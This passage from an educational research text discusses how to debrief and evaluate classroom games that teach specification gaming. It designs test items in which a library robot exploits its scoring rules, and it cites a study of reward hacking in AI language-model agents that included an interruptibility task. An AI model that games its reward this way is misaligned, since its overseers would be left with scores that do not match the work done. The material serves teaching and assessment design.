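*Expanding the green gaming horizon*, a paper on games in climate education, lists several myths, including the belief that serious games need no debriefing. It recommends debriefing partly so the instructor can discuss where the game resembles the real world and where it does not.

There is more advice than evidence on how to run a debrief. *Electronic Feedback Alone Versus Electronic Feedback Plus in-Person Debriefing* reports experts' concerns that game makers have neglected the debrief and that researchers have studied it poorly. In *Teamwork Training With a Multiplayer Game in Health Care*, students and experts debriefed themselves in groups using general questions from the game, and most of their discussions stayed superficial. The study cites research in which players given structured questions did as well without an instructor as with one, and it recommends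 asking about specific actions that the players could observe.

This advice suits the dish-washing game. Asking "Which dish earned a point while it was still dirty?" directs players' attention to the scoring, and they can answer even if nobody in the room knows much about AI, whereas "What did you learn about AI?" is likely to get a general answer about being careful with technology.

Few studies of AI games can separate the effects of the debrief from those of the play. The *Jumpy* pupils held a discussion after each stage and filled in the second questionnaire at the end, so their gains may come from the discussions. The girls who played Secret Agent answered the questionnaire before the guided discussion, so their answers mainly reflect the game. To measure what a debrief adds, a researcher could have two groups play the same game and debrief only one. The study of electronic feedback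 used a similar design with trainee anaesthetists, who all got automatic feedback from a game. Some also had a debrief in person.

### A proper test of specification gaming

A test of this lesson should use a task that is new to the players, because anyone who has just played the dish-washing game can repeat the trick of hiding dirt. For example, a library robot might have 30 minutes to put away a trolley of 60 returned books and earn 1 point for each book that leaves the trolley. Shelving a book properly takes a minute, and pushing it onto the nearest shelf takes 15 seconds. The players first read the rule and look for a way to score well without doing the job. They then see four behaviours and decide which one is specification gaming.

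| Behaviour | Points | Books in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Shelves each book properly | 30 | 30 |
| Pushes every book onto the nearest shelf | 60 | 0 |
| Shelves properly, but a faulty gripper makes it take twice as long | 15 | 15 |
| Tears pages out of the books on the trolley | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the right answer. The faulty gripper is an ordinary bug, and a pupil who chooses the torn pages is probably still thinking of the genie.

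Next, pupils fix the reward and describe any loopholes that remain. A pupil might propose giving the robot a point each time a scanner on the correct shelf reads a book's label. This stops the robot from using the nearest shelf, but the robot could still take one book off the correct shelf and put it back every ten seconds, earning 180 points in half an hour. A pupil who notices this deserves more marks than one who only proposes the scanner. Two people who do not know which lesson each pupil had should mark the answers independently, as in the summer workshop study.

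The test also needs a reward that none of the listed behaviours can exploit. Otherwise, a pupil who has only learned to suspect every rule would get full marks. It should also ask for reasons, because a pupil can choose the right answer by accident. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI models tested on tasks with a visible reward and a hidden one for safety. In a task about letting people interrupt the system, some models earned a high hidden reward only because they had misunderstood their surroundings. A pupil might likewise pick the second row because pushing books about sounds naughty, without looking at the points.

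*AI Finds A Way* describes NetHack, a video game whose goal is to reach an ending called Ascension. Researchers commonly train programs to raise its score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon. Older students could look for ways to raise the score without getting any closer to Ascension.

Half the classes in such a study would play the game, and the other half would have an ordinary lesson of equal length, with the same examples and debrief questions. Both groups would take the test before the lesson, straight after it, and about six weeks later, with different tasks each time. The comparison classes should not play the game until after the last test. This would not have been possible with the *Jumpy* study's timetable, because all the pupils had played the game by the end of the day.

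The main obstacle is the number of pupils needed. A study would need about 98 pupils per lesson to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, if they all learned separately. In classes of 25 with a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, which raises the number to about 333 pupils, or 14 classes, per lesson. Few makers of card games can recruit 28 classes. They could manage with fewer by randomly dividing each class between the two lessons, which would largely cancel out differences between schools and classes, although the pupils in each half would still share a discussion. Even a trial with two classes would show whether the questions are too easy, as they seem to have been for Guess Whose Face.
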